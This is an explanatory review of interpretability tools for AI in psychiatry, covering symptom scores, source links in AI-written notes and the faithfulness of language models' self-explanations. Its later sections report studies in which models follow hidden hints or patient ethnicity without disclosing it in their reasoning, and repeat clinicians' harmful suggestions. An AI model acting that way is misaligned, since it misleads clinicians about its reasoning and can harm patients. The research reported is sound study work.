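*HiMA-MDD* (2026) scores interviews on the eight-question version of the questionnaire and shows quotations for each score. In one example, it gave depressed mood the maximum score of 3 for someone who said he had hit rock bottom and doubted that his medication helped. His own answer was also 3. But a 3 means "nearly every day," and neither quotation shows how often he felt that way. A clinician could confirm the low mood from the quotations but would have to ask about its frequency.

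Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, tried to read symptoms from a language model's internal calculations, without asking it to write an answer. Their strength scores for symptoms of mood, bodily complaints and suicidality followed the same order as clinicians' ratings. A single overall depression signal separated depressive from other text with an AUC of 0.789, meaning a random depressive text would score higher than a random non-depressive one about 79% of the time. The method is promising as a source of symptom scores, but many individual texts would still get a misleading score.

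The closest of these systems to a full concept bottleneck analyzes voice recordings. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) had a model rate recordings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as speech tempo and pitch variability. A separate classifier then used only those ratings to predict whether each of 116 speakers had a diagnosis of depression, and it was right for 86% of them. Slow, monotonous speech influenced the predictions most, which fits psychiatric descriptions of depressed speech, although some speakers without depression also talked that way.

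A clinician could in principle change "speech tempo: 2" to "4" for someone who always talks slowly, but Chen and Hirschberg did not test this. A clinician could work out the effect by hand in the invented example, but would need software to see it here because their classifier combines 100 decision trees.

### When a symptom score is misleading

A concept's score can carry information about something other than that concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the developers of the three-symptom model trained both parts together to predict depression as accurately as possible. If people who mention losing a job are often depressed, and the model has no concept for unemployment, it may learn to raise the fatigue score whenever someone mentions losing a job. The patient in the example might then get 0.8 for fatigue because he mentioned losing his, even though he said he was only a little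 tired. A clinician who corrected the score to 0.3 would lower the probability of depression from 0.79 to 0.70. Her correction would be accurate, but it would also remove the information about his job, and the new prediction could be worse.

Developers can reduce leakage by training the two parts separately, so that the first part learns to score symptoms without being adjusted to improve the prediction. Chen and Hirschberg did this and limited each rating to five levels, so that it could carry less hidden information. Neither measure guarantees that a rating reflects the symptom it is named for. Before Chen and Hirschberg trained the audio model on clinicians' voice ratings, its score for the overall severity of a voice problem agreed with human ratings better than its other scores did. They suspect that this score partly reflected whether the speaker's words made sense.

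After that training, the voice-quality scores still agreed only moderately with human ratings (average correlation 0.52). The best depression results used a different set of concepts, which describe how people speak and would be the most useful to a psychiatrist. Chen and Hirschberg report no comparison with human ratings for those concepts.

Software can also attach speech to the wrong symptom, so an explanation may describe a patient's answer under the wrong heading. Two human experts divided 50 of CHiRPE's transcripts by symptom, and the software's divisions scored 0.817 against theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports a more basic problem, that the language model could not reliably list the 24 symptoms on the rating scale it was supposed to use. The researchers gave it the full instructions, and had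 to add that a score of 1 meant "not present" because the instructions left this out.

Even a correct match depends on how someone has defined the symptom. The PHQ-9 has one question for both sleeping too little and sleeping too much, so a high sleep score could describe two patients with opposite problems. A developer could use two concepts instead, but then the scores would no longer match the questionnaire. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) points out that the concepts that predict best may not match experts' intuitions. Its method finds several sets of concepts that explain the data and lets an expert choose one. This gives clinicians a say in the categories, but two experts could choose different sets.

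### When the clinician's correction is wrong

The model applies a clinician's correction whether or not it is right. If the patient in the example did have insomnia and had made up the story about the wedding, the clinician's change would lower his predicted probability of depression just as much.

A clinician's correction can also rely on a different definition of a symptom from the one in the model's training data. Suppose a patient is exhausted by chemotherapy. Her psychiatrist might set fatigue to 0 because it doesn't seem to be a sign of depression. But if "fatigue" in the training records meant tiredness from any cause, a score of 0 means that the patient isn't tired. Developers could avoid this by adding "present, but due to something else" as a separate choice and training the model to use it.

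Clinicians may disagree about whether there is anything to correct. *DepressLLM* (2025) includes psychiatrists' comments on a language model's assessments of people's accounts of their lives. In one case, a psychiatrist objected that the model had treated past symptoms as current and missed signs of resilience. A second psychiatrist thought the same assessment was appropriate because the person often mentioned panic and depression. If each had used a model they could correct, the same account could have produced two different predictions. Saving the original score, the new score and the reason for the change would help a colleague see where the psychiatrists differed.

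### A system designed for disagreement

*Heart2Mind* (Nguyen, Rahimi and colleagues) lets users argue against a prediction instead of editing the concepts behind it. The patient wears a chest strap that records the time between heartbeats for at least 70 minutes. A model then classifies the recording as "control" or "treatment" (schizophrenia or bipolar disorder). The model was 91.7% accurate in a test on 60 people, half of whom had one of these diagnoses.

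Heart2Mind's screen shows the heartbeat recording, the prediction and a chatbot, and marks the parts of the recording where two explanation methods disagree. One method shows which parts the model gave most weight as it processed the recording, and the other works backwards from the prediction to find the parts that affected it most. The intensive-care staff in the Australian study were not very concerned about such disagreements, but Heart2Mind uses them as a warning. Wrong predictions had about seven marked areas on average, compared with fewer than one for correct predictions. The idea is useful, but the evidence includes only six wrong predictions, and the developers chose the cut-off from the same data.

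The chatbot receives the prediction and heart measurements for the whole recording and for each marked area. It can keep or overturn the prediction. The user can question the chatbot's reasons, ask for more analysis and make the final decision. Without a user's help, the best of three language models kept all 54 correct predictions and overturned three of the six wrong ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the system with 12 people, each of whom reviewed two cases. In the first case, the model was right. Seven participants already agreed with it, and the other five changed their minds after talking to the chatbot. In the second case, the model was wrong and the chatbot had overturned its prediction. Eleven participants ended with the correct answer, including eight who had it from the start. The twelfth thought the irregular heartbeats were a recording error and kept the wrong answer.

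The chatbot was right in both cases, so the study shows that it can lead people to a correct answer, but not whether they would reject a wrong one. The method for scoring how well the person and the chatbot reached a decision also gives no score when the chatbot's own answer is wrong, even though that is when a clinician most needs to challenge it.

In the published conversations, participants mostly challenged the chatbot by asking whether it was sure. It replied that it was and gave more heart measurements. One participant told it that its answer contradicted both the original model and his own judgement, and asked it to revise carefully. The chatbot kept its answer, which was correct. None of these challenges gave it new evidence about the patient, so they don't show how it would respond to a good objection.

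None of the 12 was a psychiatrist. Seven worked in AI, two in biomedical engineering, two in human-computer interaction and one in cognitive psychology. The psychologist asked whether the heart patterns were specific to psychiatric disorders, which is probably what a clinician would ask first. The chatbot replied that they were not and listed other possible causes, including heart disease, diabetes, an overactive thyroid and sleep apnoea. A psychiatrist would need the patient's medical history to rule those out, but the chatbot receives only age, sex and heart data.

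## Links from AI-written notes and drafts to their sources

When software drafts a sentence such as "sleep has improved," the most useful explanation is usually the passage where the patient said so. A *source link* connects a generated statement to the part of the record or transcript it is based on. CHiRPE's quotations served a similar purpose, although the quotation about guilt didn't support the claim about how often the guilt occurred.

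### How a source link is made

A typical system makes its links in four steps:

1. Software divides the transcript or record into numbered passages. If there is too much text, it first retrieves the passages that look relevant.
2. A language model writes each sentence along with the numbers of the passages it used.
3. Software checks that those passages exist and that they support the sentence.
4. The screen shows a symbol after the sentence. Hovering over it displays the passage, and clicking opens the passage in its original place.

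Some systems write the text first, then look for supporting passages. A link made this way may not show what the model relied on, but it can still help a clinician check whether the patient said what the text reports.

The third step involves checking that the linked words appear in the source and that they support the note. Suppose a note says "stopped taking lithium" and links to "I've thought about stopping my lithium." A simple text search can confirm that the patient said those words, but someone or something has to check their meaning to find that they don't support the note.

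Software can do much of this second check. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on summaries of hospital stays in which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians about 93.2% of the statements. The paper's own audit of AI scribes, which are programs that write notes from recorded consultations, found a harder case in which two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the clinician's first mention of the treatment would look correct to anyone who didn't read on, which is a good reason to let clinicians open the full conversation as well as see a short quotation.

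### CAIA in online counselling

In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) tested CAIA, a set of AI tools for counsellors in Germany who advise people by email. CAIA summarises the client's messages and suggests ways to understand the case or continue the conversation, but the counsellor still writes the reply.

The left half of the screen shows the emails, and the right half shows the AI output in panels that the counsellor opens one at a time. In panels with source links, a bold quotation mark follows each relevant bullet point. Hovering over the mark shows the source passage, and clicking it takes the counsellor to the client's message. Counsellors can edit the text in every panel and use AI buttons to replace a word or rephrase a sentence. If a rephrased sentence keeps its old link, someone needs to check that the passage still supports the new wording.

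Most of the tools also draw on counselling literature. The exception is a diagram of the people in the client's life, because in early tests that used the literature, the diagram included people the client had never mentioned. A source link therefore has to show whether a statement comes from the client or from the literature.

Thirty-four professional counsellors used CAIA for four weeks. Nine specialised in family and youth counselling and 14 in addiction, and the other 11 had recently qualified in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played their clients, acting out realistic cases. The counsellors and students exchanged 321 messages in 36 email threads, and CAIA produced 1,257 outputs. Three counsellors declined tracking, so the usage figures cover the other 31, who opened panels 1,128 times.

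| AI tool | Source links described | Share of panel openings | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's goals | Yes | 13.1% | 5 | 4 |
| Summary of each message | Yes | 15.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Client's current situation | Yes | 12.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Diagram of relationships | No | 11.7% | 1 | 14 |
| Hypotheses about the case | No | 15.8% | 3 | 7 |
| Suggestions for the next step | No | 16.8% | 8 | 5 |

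The table leaves out a seventh tool, which writes subject lines, because it appeared automatically and nobody commented on it. The remaining panel openings were for ordinary notes and highlighting.

Counsellors opened the hypotheses and suggestions panels most often, although these had no source links. A hypothesis about a family's relationships may draw on a whole correspondence, so it is harder to link to a single sentence. Counsellors had the hypotheses or suggestions panel open in about 26% of the sessions in which they typed a reply, compared with 18% for the panels that extract information. In 29 of 741 recorded moves between panels, they went between the hypotheses and the summary of the client's situation, which Steigerwald and colleagues interpret as checking interpretations against facts.

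One counsellor said that CAIA had "entered information with no basis in the message content." A source link could help a counsellor catch that error. Another counsellor complained that the extracted information left out something crucial. A link could not have shown that omission.

Steigerwald and colleagues do not report how many outputs counsellors edited or how often they used the source links, so the study can't show whether the links helped. The study may also overstate normal use, because the researchers asked counsellors to explore the tools and leave feedback.

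### MIND and the clinician cockpit

Source links can also lead to data other than text. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe a dashboard that combines clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores, and sleep and activity data from phones and wearable devices. They designed it with five mental health clinicians over two months. The early versions had many charts, but the clinicians preferred text because charts were less familiar to them. They might have only five minutes to prepare for a patient, so they asked for a simple screen without too much text or too many charts. The clinicians also wanted to trace every AI-generated statement to the original data so that they could verify and challenge the statement.

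MIND's main screen shows short statements on cards. A button on each card opens the evidence, which includes charts, highlighted passages and the full clinical notes. To produce a statement about sleep, the software first runs statistical tests for changes since the last appointment. It writes each result as a sentence, for example that average sleep fell from one value to another. A language model combines these sentences into a statement and lists the results it used. Another step then rewrites the statement in clearer language.

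Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the final rewrite can change a statement's meaning. The evidence would then support the original statement but not the one on the screen. During development, a clinician objected to "Sleep disturbances co-occur with high negative affect and digital rumination," and asked for more descriptive wording. A chart can show varied bedtimes but not rumination.

In the evaluation, 16 licensed clinicians each spent six minutes reviewing one simulated patient with MIND and six minutes reviewing another with a simpler dashboard, which showed the same types of data on four separate tabs. All 16 preferred MIND. On a seven-point scale, they rated MIND higher for revealing hidden information (5.75 versus 3.93) and supporting decisions (5.68 versus 4.62), but rated the two almost the same for trustworthiness (5.93 versus 5.87). Clinicians could see the underlying data in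 both versions, so the study mainly tested MIND's presentation and can't isolate the effect of its links.

Four participants said the option to open the evidence made them trust MIND more. One would generally trust the AI as long as she could check the raw data. That is reasonable if she does check it, but having the option could make her just as confident even if she never used it. Zou and colleagues report that most clinicians looked at the raw data, although two seemed to trust the AI too much. Two clinicians had approved the AI-generated material before the study, so the study wasn't designed to test whether participants would spot a false statement.

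Some participants worried about keeping full therapy transcripts in patients' records, where a data breach could expose them or a court could use them as evidence. But if a clinic deletes a transcript to protect the patient's privacy, source links to it stop working.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler arrangement, the "clinician cockpit." It comes from general medicine, and the researchers tested it with actors who described symptoms to an AI system by text. The reviewing doctor sees the full transcript on the left, an editable note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. She has to find the supporting passages herself, but can also see what the AI left out of the note.

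Even the full transcript doesn't reveal every gap in a note. In an example from the study, the note left out that the patient might need hospital care. This was a judgement rather than something the patient had said, so the doctor had to use her medical knowledge to notice it was missing.

### A fully linked note with a serious omission

In this invented example, a therapist receives a draft note with a source link for every sentence:

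| Sentence in the note | Linked passage |
|---|---|
| Sleeps about six hours a night, which is an improvement. | "I'm sleeping better. Six hours, most nights." |
| Takes her antidepressant every morning. | "I haven't missed a morning." |
| Returns to work part-time on Monday. | "I'm back on Monday, half days to start with." |

The therapist had also asked whether the patient had thought about ending her life. She replied, "No, not really. Not while my mum's still alive." The note doesn't mention this.

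All three links are accurate, so the therapist could open each one and find no mistake. But the note has no sentence about suicide, so no link leads to the client's answer. That answer could matter a great deal, especially if her mother is ill.

Automated checks have trouble with omissions for a similar reason. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from some medical notes and added or altered facts in others. They then asked AI systems to score each flawed note and its original separately. Depending on the system, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where 50% is no better than chance.

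The systems did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. In the invented example, this method might list "qualified denial of suicidal thoughts" and report that it was missing from the note.

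Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. People can therefore find gaps, but source links lead to passages the note already uses. A therapist looking for an omission has to start with the conversation, or at least with a list of topics the note should cover.

### When the linked passage is misleading

Suppose the therapist's software had written "denies suicidal thoughts" and linked it to "No, not really." The quote is accurate, but it leaves out the condition that follows, and the note records a hesitant answer as a clear one.

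Small changes in wording can change the meaning of a note even when the original is unambiguous. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes for patients. The model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts, which left out suicidal intentions and behaviour. A reader who followed a link back to the original note could easily accept the two as equivalent.

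Other errors in the study included attributing one family member's actions to another and adding speculation. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so newer software may make fewer such errors.

Rewording a conversation in clinical language can also make an assessment seem more formal than it was. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* quotes a clinician who had asked whether a patient could hear voices. The software wrote "denied auditory hallucinations," which the clinician considered a very good interpretation. But according to the study, this wording may imply that the clinician specifically assessed that symptom. A link to the question and answer would let a later reader judge how thorough the assessment was.

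A transcript loses much of how a person said something. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, a doctor complained that a scribe missed subtleties because "how you say things is different." *Beyond human ears* points out that audio scribes also miss body language and visible distress. In therapy, a long silence before "I'm fine" may be more informative than the answer. A link to the audio recording would let the clinician hear that silence but not see the patient's expression.

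The transcript can also be wrong. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe on six simulated psychiatric interviews in Berlin. In one interview, the patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards as a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only "O I D." The software also misheard drug names and turned high blood pressure into "hypothermia." If a note repeated one of these mistakes, its source link would lead to a transcript that seemed to confirm it. A clinician could discover the error only by remembering the interview, consulting another record or playing the audio.

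On average, 9.44% of the words were wrong, missing or added, or about 250 errors in an interview of average length. The researchers removed sounds such as "hmm" before calculating this figure, so it doesn't count any that the software may have left out, even though hesitation can matter in psychiatry.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

Gülegen and colleagues also compared the scribe's psychiatric reports with those written by the interviewers. They broke each report into items, such as whether the patient used alcohol or had visual hallucinations, and checked each item against the recording. The AI reports were correct on 78% of the items and the human reports on 94%.

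These figures make both kinds of report look more accurate than they were, because many items were absent in a given patient and a report could get them right by not mentioning them. The researchers also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the report includes. A perfect score is 1, and the AI scored 0.55 while the humans scored 0.89. The AI had particular difficulty describing patients' symptoms and mental state. The gap is large, but the study included only six interviews and used GPT-4, which is also an older system.

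Larger studies exist in general medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one serious error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, which could not have taken place. A source link might expose this kind of invention quickly, because there would be no examination to link to.

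The error rate depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. When the researchers replaced the AI reviewer's strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. This makes studies hard to compare. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits, but only 23.1% in this audit.

Error rates can also look lower when counted per sentence than per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, while the notes left out clinically relevant material from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. If the inventions were spread randomly across sentences, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one.

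None of these figures comes from psychotherapy, where a note may need to preserve more of a person's story. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes higher for clarity than for accuracy or thoroughness. Psychologists rated the notes lower than physicians did for conciseness, possibly because short summaries lost social context. These ratings are opinions from a small study and don't measure how many errors the notes contained.

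The UK charity CARE (2026) reports research by the Ada Lovelace Institute showing that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. Some social workers had seen false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning could affect decisions about a person long after the conversation, especially if the next worker sees only the record.

The institute interviewed 39 social workers across 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Interviews can identify serious problems but can't establish an error rate. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding from the interviews that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but disagree about how reliable the tools are and what human review involves.

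Some omissions become visible only when someone compares many records. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes a study in which AI summaries of care notes used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them as less serious. A social worker could open every source link in one woman's summary and find accurate quotations, but couldn't tell from them that the software might have described a man with the same needs differently.

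## Reasons a language model gives for its own suggestion

A source link leads to words that a patient or colleague said or wrote. A language model can also write its own reasons for a suggestion, such as "I recommend an antipsychotic because the patient has heard voices for three months." This is called a *self-explanation*. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that self-explanations are easy to obtain and often appear convincing to users.

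### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece by running a long numerical calculation on all the text so far, including what it has just written. It can give its reasons before or after its answer.

If the reasons come first, the model writes a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, and then the answer. The steps can affect the answer because they become part of the text the model works from. But that text also includes the original case, and details of the case can affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

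If a language model gives its reasons after its answer, those reasons can't have affected the answer. Once the model has written "schizophrenia," it continues with text that fits that diagnosis. It could have written an equally fluent case for depression if that had been its answer.

Both kinds of self-explanation are text that the model generates, unlike Shapley values, which software calculates by varying the inputs. Nothing in the way the model generates this text guarantees that it matches what determined the answer.

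### Changing one detail

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input:

1. They give the model a case and save its answer and reasons.
2. They change one detail and leave every other word the same.
3. They run both versions many times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.
4. If the answers differ by more than chance, the detail influenced them. The researchers then check whether the reasons mention it.

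An invented vignette describes a 24-year-old man who has slept badly and avoided his friends since his father died three months ago. He feels worthless, has stopped going to work, and sometimes hears his father calling him at night. The vignette has two versions, one describing him as white and the other as Black. The model processes each version 20 times.

| Result | White patient | Black patient |
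|---|---|---|
| Depression with psychotic features | 16 | 7 |
| Schizophrenia | 4 | 13 |
| Reasons that mention ethnicity | 0 | 0 |

When the model suggests schizophrenia, it cites the voice, the withdrawal from friends and the absence from work. All three are true, but they appear in both versions, so they can't explain why the diagnosis changed. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Ethnicity influenced the diagnosis, but the model did not include it in its reasons.

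A psychiatrist would see only one version, and every reason in it would match her interview.

A language model's reasons can mention a detail without disclosing that it had any influence, as in "The patient's ethnicity is not relevant here." Counting mentions is therefore not enough to measure disclosure. The scoring guide in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which covers clinical questions, therefore separates reasoning that uses a cue to reach the answer from reasoning that notes the cue only at the end, to check an answer already reached.

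Test results for one model may not apply to another. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds a separate set of test questions for each model, because a change that influences one model may have no effect on another. A clinic that switches models would need to repeat the test.

### How often the reasons leave out an influence

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B," and in one condition the hint was always wrong.

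| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Claude disclosed the hint far more often in its explanations but was no less likely to follow it. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers' software searched for particular wording and could have missed subtle references.

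An explicit hint is an extreme case, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But clinical records contain hints too. A referral letter might say "probably borderline personality disorder," and a model could adopt that diagnosis and justify it entirely from the patient's symptoms. Anyone who read only the explanation would think the symptoms had led to the diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hints, because a case may contain several clues that each point to the same diagnosis. Removing one would then leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used them all.

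In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to medical questions, such as replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever." Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the reasoning didn't include the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When the researchers changed a question from acute to chronic mountain sickness, one model's reasoning was still about the acute form.

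Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was often correct. A model might also have used a new detail without repeating it. Xu and colleagues therefore altered or removed steps in the reasoning and let the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the others were small, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

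Xu and colleagues call a model's reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer.

An influence can also be hard to find in reasoning that does affect the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers that a hint might lead to an obviously illogical step or might slightly bias many steps. If the bias is spread over many steps, a clinician could read every sentence and find none clearly wrong. Researchers can look for the difference between these cases by making the model rewrite its reasoning from different points.

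A model's explanation can sometimes reveal a problem with its suggestion. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) describes a question about a 40-year-old woman with a painless neck swelling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the correct thyroid disease until researchers added an instruction about diversity. It then chose the wrong disease, and its explanation mentioned demographic groups. A doctor who read that explanation could have asked why demographic groups mattered to this patient.

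### Bias in psychiatric recommendations

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first half of the faithfulness test on psychiatric cases. They wrote 1,152 vignettes that differed only in the patient's background, including race, gender and income. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, gave a diagnosis for each.

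The models almost always diagnosed anorexia when its signs were explicit. When the signs were ambiguous, they diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients.

The paper's summary says that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The diagnosis rates were 62% and 24.8%. The first is two and a half times the second, which is still a large difference for patients with identical symptoms.

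The study doesn't establish which group received the better diagnoses. In the published example of an ambiguous case, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and a body image assessment finds nothing unusual. Depression could be a reasonable diagnosis there, and if so, the models may have missed depression in the white patients.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a smaller medical model on ten cases. Diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American. The bias was greatest in schizophrenia cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*.

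The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. Their results were mixed, and one found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between groups. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a description of race or ethnicity changed the diagnosis that a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave for a woman with breathlessness and weight loss, although this case was chosen because the effect was clear.

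Neither psychiatric study shows whether written reasons would have disclosed the bias. McCalla and colleagues told the models not to give reasons, because single diagnoses are easier to compare. In the other study, two psychologists scored the outputs for bias, but not for whether the explanations acknowledged the patient's race. But ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned even an explicit hint, so a clinician can't assume that ethnicity had no effect just because the reasons don't mention it.

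Researchers can also look for bias inside a model. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. In hospital discharge summaries, one pattern responded to mentions of Black patients and also to mentions of cocaine abuse and a past jail term for armed robbery. A link like this could affect a recommendation without appearing in the reasons the model gives. Finding the link doesn't prove that it changed any particular recommendation, and a clinic can't look for one if the vendor keeps the model's internals private.

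### When the model adopts the clinician's view

A psychiatrist might type, "I think this is borderline personality disorder. What do you think?" The model agrees and cites the patient's self-harm and unstable relationships. Both details are accurate, but the psychiatrist can't tell whether the model would have suggested the same diagnosis if she hadn't named it.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "content steering" for when a model repeats a clinician's ideas as though it had reached them independently. The researchers tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases. The versions differed mainly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each model first worked on the case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction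 to do its own analysis.

After seeing an expert's list, the models included at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this improvement probably came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis.

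The models were less likely to include the correct diagnosis when a misleading list left it out. The rate fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead, but didn't consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, which independent clinicians sorted by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, the most serious category. GPT-5 repeated 25.9% of them at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

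Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across the models, repetition of the most dangerous steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. But repeated runs take more computing and can't remove a mistake the model makes almost every time.

Psychiatry may be especially vulnerable because its cases are often ambiguous. Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment in which people went along with a group's wrong answer (*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*). They asked GPT-4o to match circles, identify a brain tumour on a scan, and decide whether a child's drawing of a house suggested depression, ADHD or typical development. Some prompts began with five wrong answers from supposed colleagues.

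| Task | No colleagues' answers | Five wrong answers | A mix of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Identifying a tumour | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Assessing a child's drawing | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern fits the idea that uncertainty makes a model easier to sway, but each figure comes from only ten trials of one older model. Diagnosing someone from a drawing of a house is also subjective, so the "correct" answer was a matter of expert opinion. GPT-4o could reply only with a letter, so the experiment doesn't show what reasons it would have given for changing its answer.

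A second opinion is useful only if it is at least partly independent. Suppose a psychiatrist and a model are each right 70% of the time when they choose between two diagnoses. If they choose independently, they are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (49 ÷ 58). If the model always copies the psychiatrist, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. If it copies her in half the cases and chooses independently in the rest, they are right about 75% of the time when they agree.

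The simplest protection is for the psychiatrist to ask for the model's suggestion before giving her own view, and to save that first answer. She also has to consider what is already in the model's input. If it includes previous notes in which she calls the patient "borderline," it includes her view even if she leaves it out of the question.

### What a clinician can still check

The strongest argument for self-explanations is that a clinician can use them to find mistakes without trusting the model. Suppose a model recommends lithium and writes that the patient's kidney function is normal. The psychiatrist checks the latest blood test and finds that kidney function is abnormal. She now has good reason to reconsider the drug, whether or not the model's statement about the kidneys affected its recommendation.

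An explanation can also reveal a missed guideline. If a model recommends valproate for a 26-year-old woman because it worked for her before, a psychiatrist should notice that the reasons don't mention pregnancy. Valproate can seriously harm an unborn child, and guidelines restrict its use in women who could become pregnant.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 invented cases and asked how soon each person needed help. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In their written reasons, the chatbots often described the person as getting much worse, but justified the delay by the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence.

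A clinician can see that this argument is wrong, because a severely depressed man who has stopped drinking water needs help immediately, even if he has no plan to kill himself. But the researchers already knew which answers were wrong when they examined the reasons. Other experiments have tested whether doctors notice such errors in practice and make better decisions as a result.

The chatbots' confidence ratings were high for all 23 of these errors and for 95.6% of their answers overall, so the ratings did not flag the errors. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* found no correlation between the confidence that GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported on psychiatry exam questions and their accuracy.

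A well-argued explanation can also support a dangerous treatment. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence in which toxic substances replaced real treatments. Some models committed to an answer and wrote plausible explanations for it instead of expressing uncertainty. A clinician who compared such an explanation with the supplied evidence wouldn't find the problem, because the evidence itself was false. The clinician would have to recognise that the substance was toxic.

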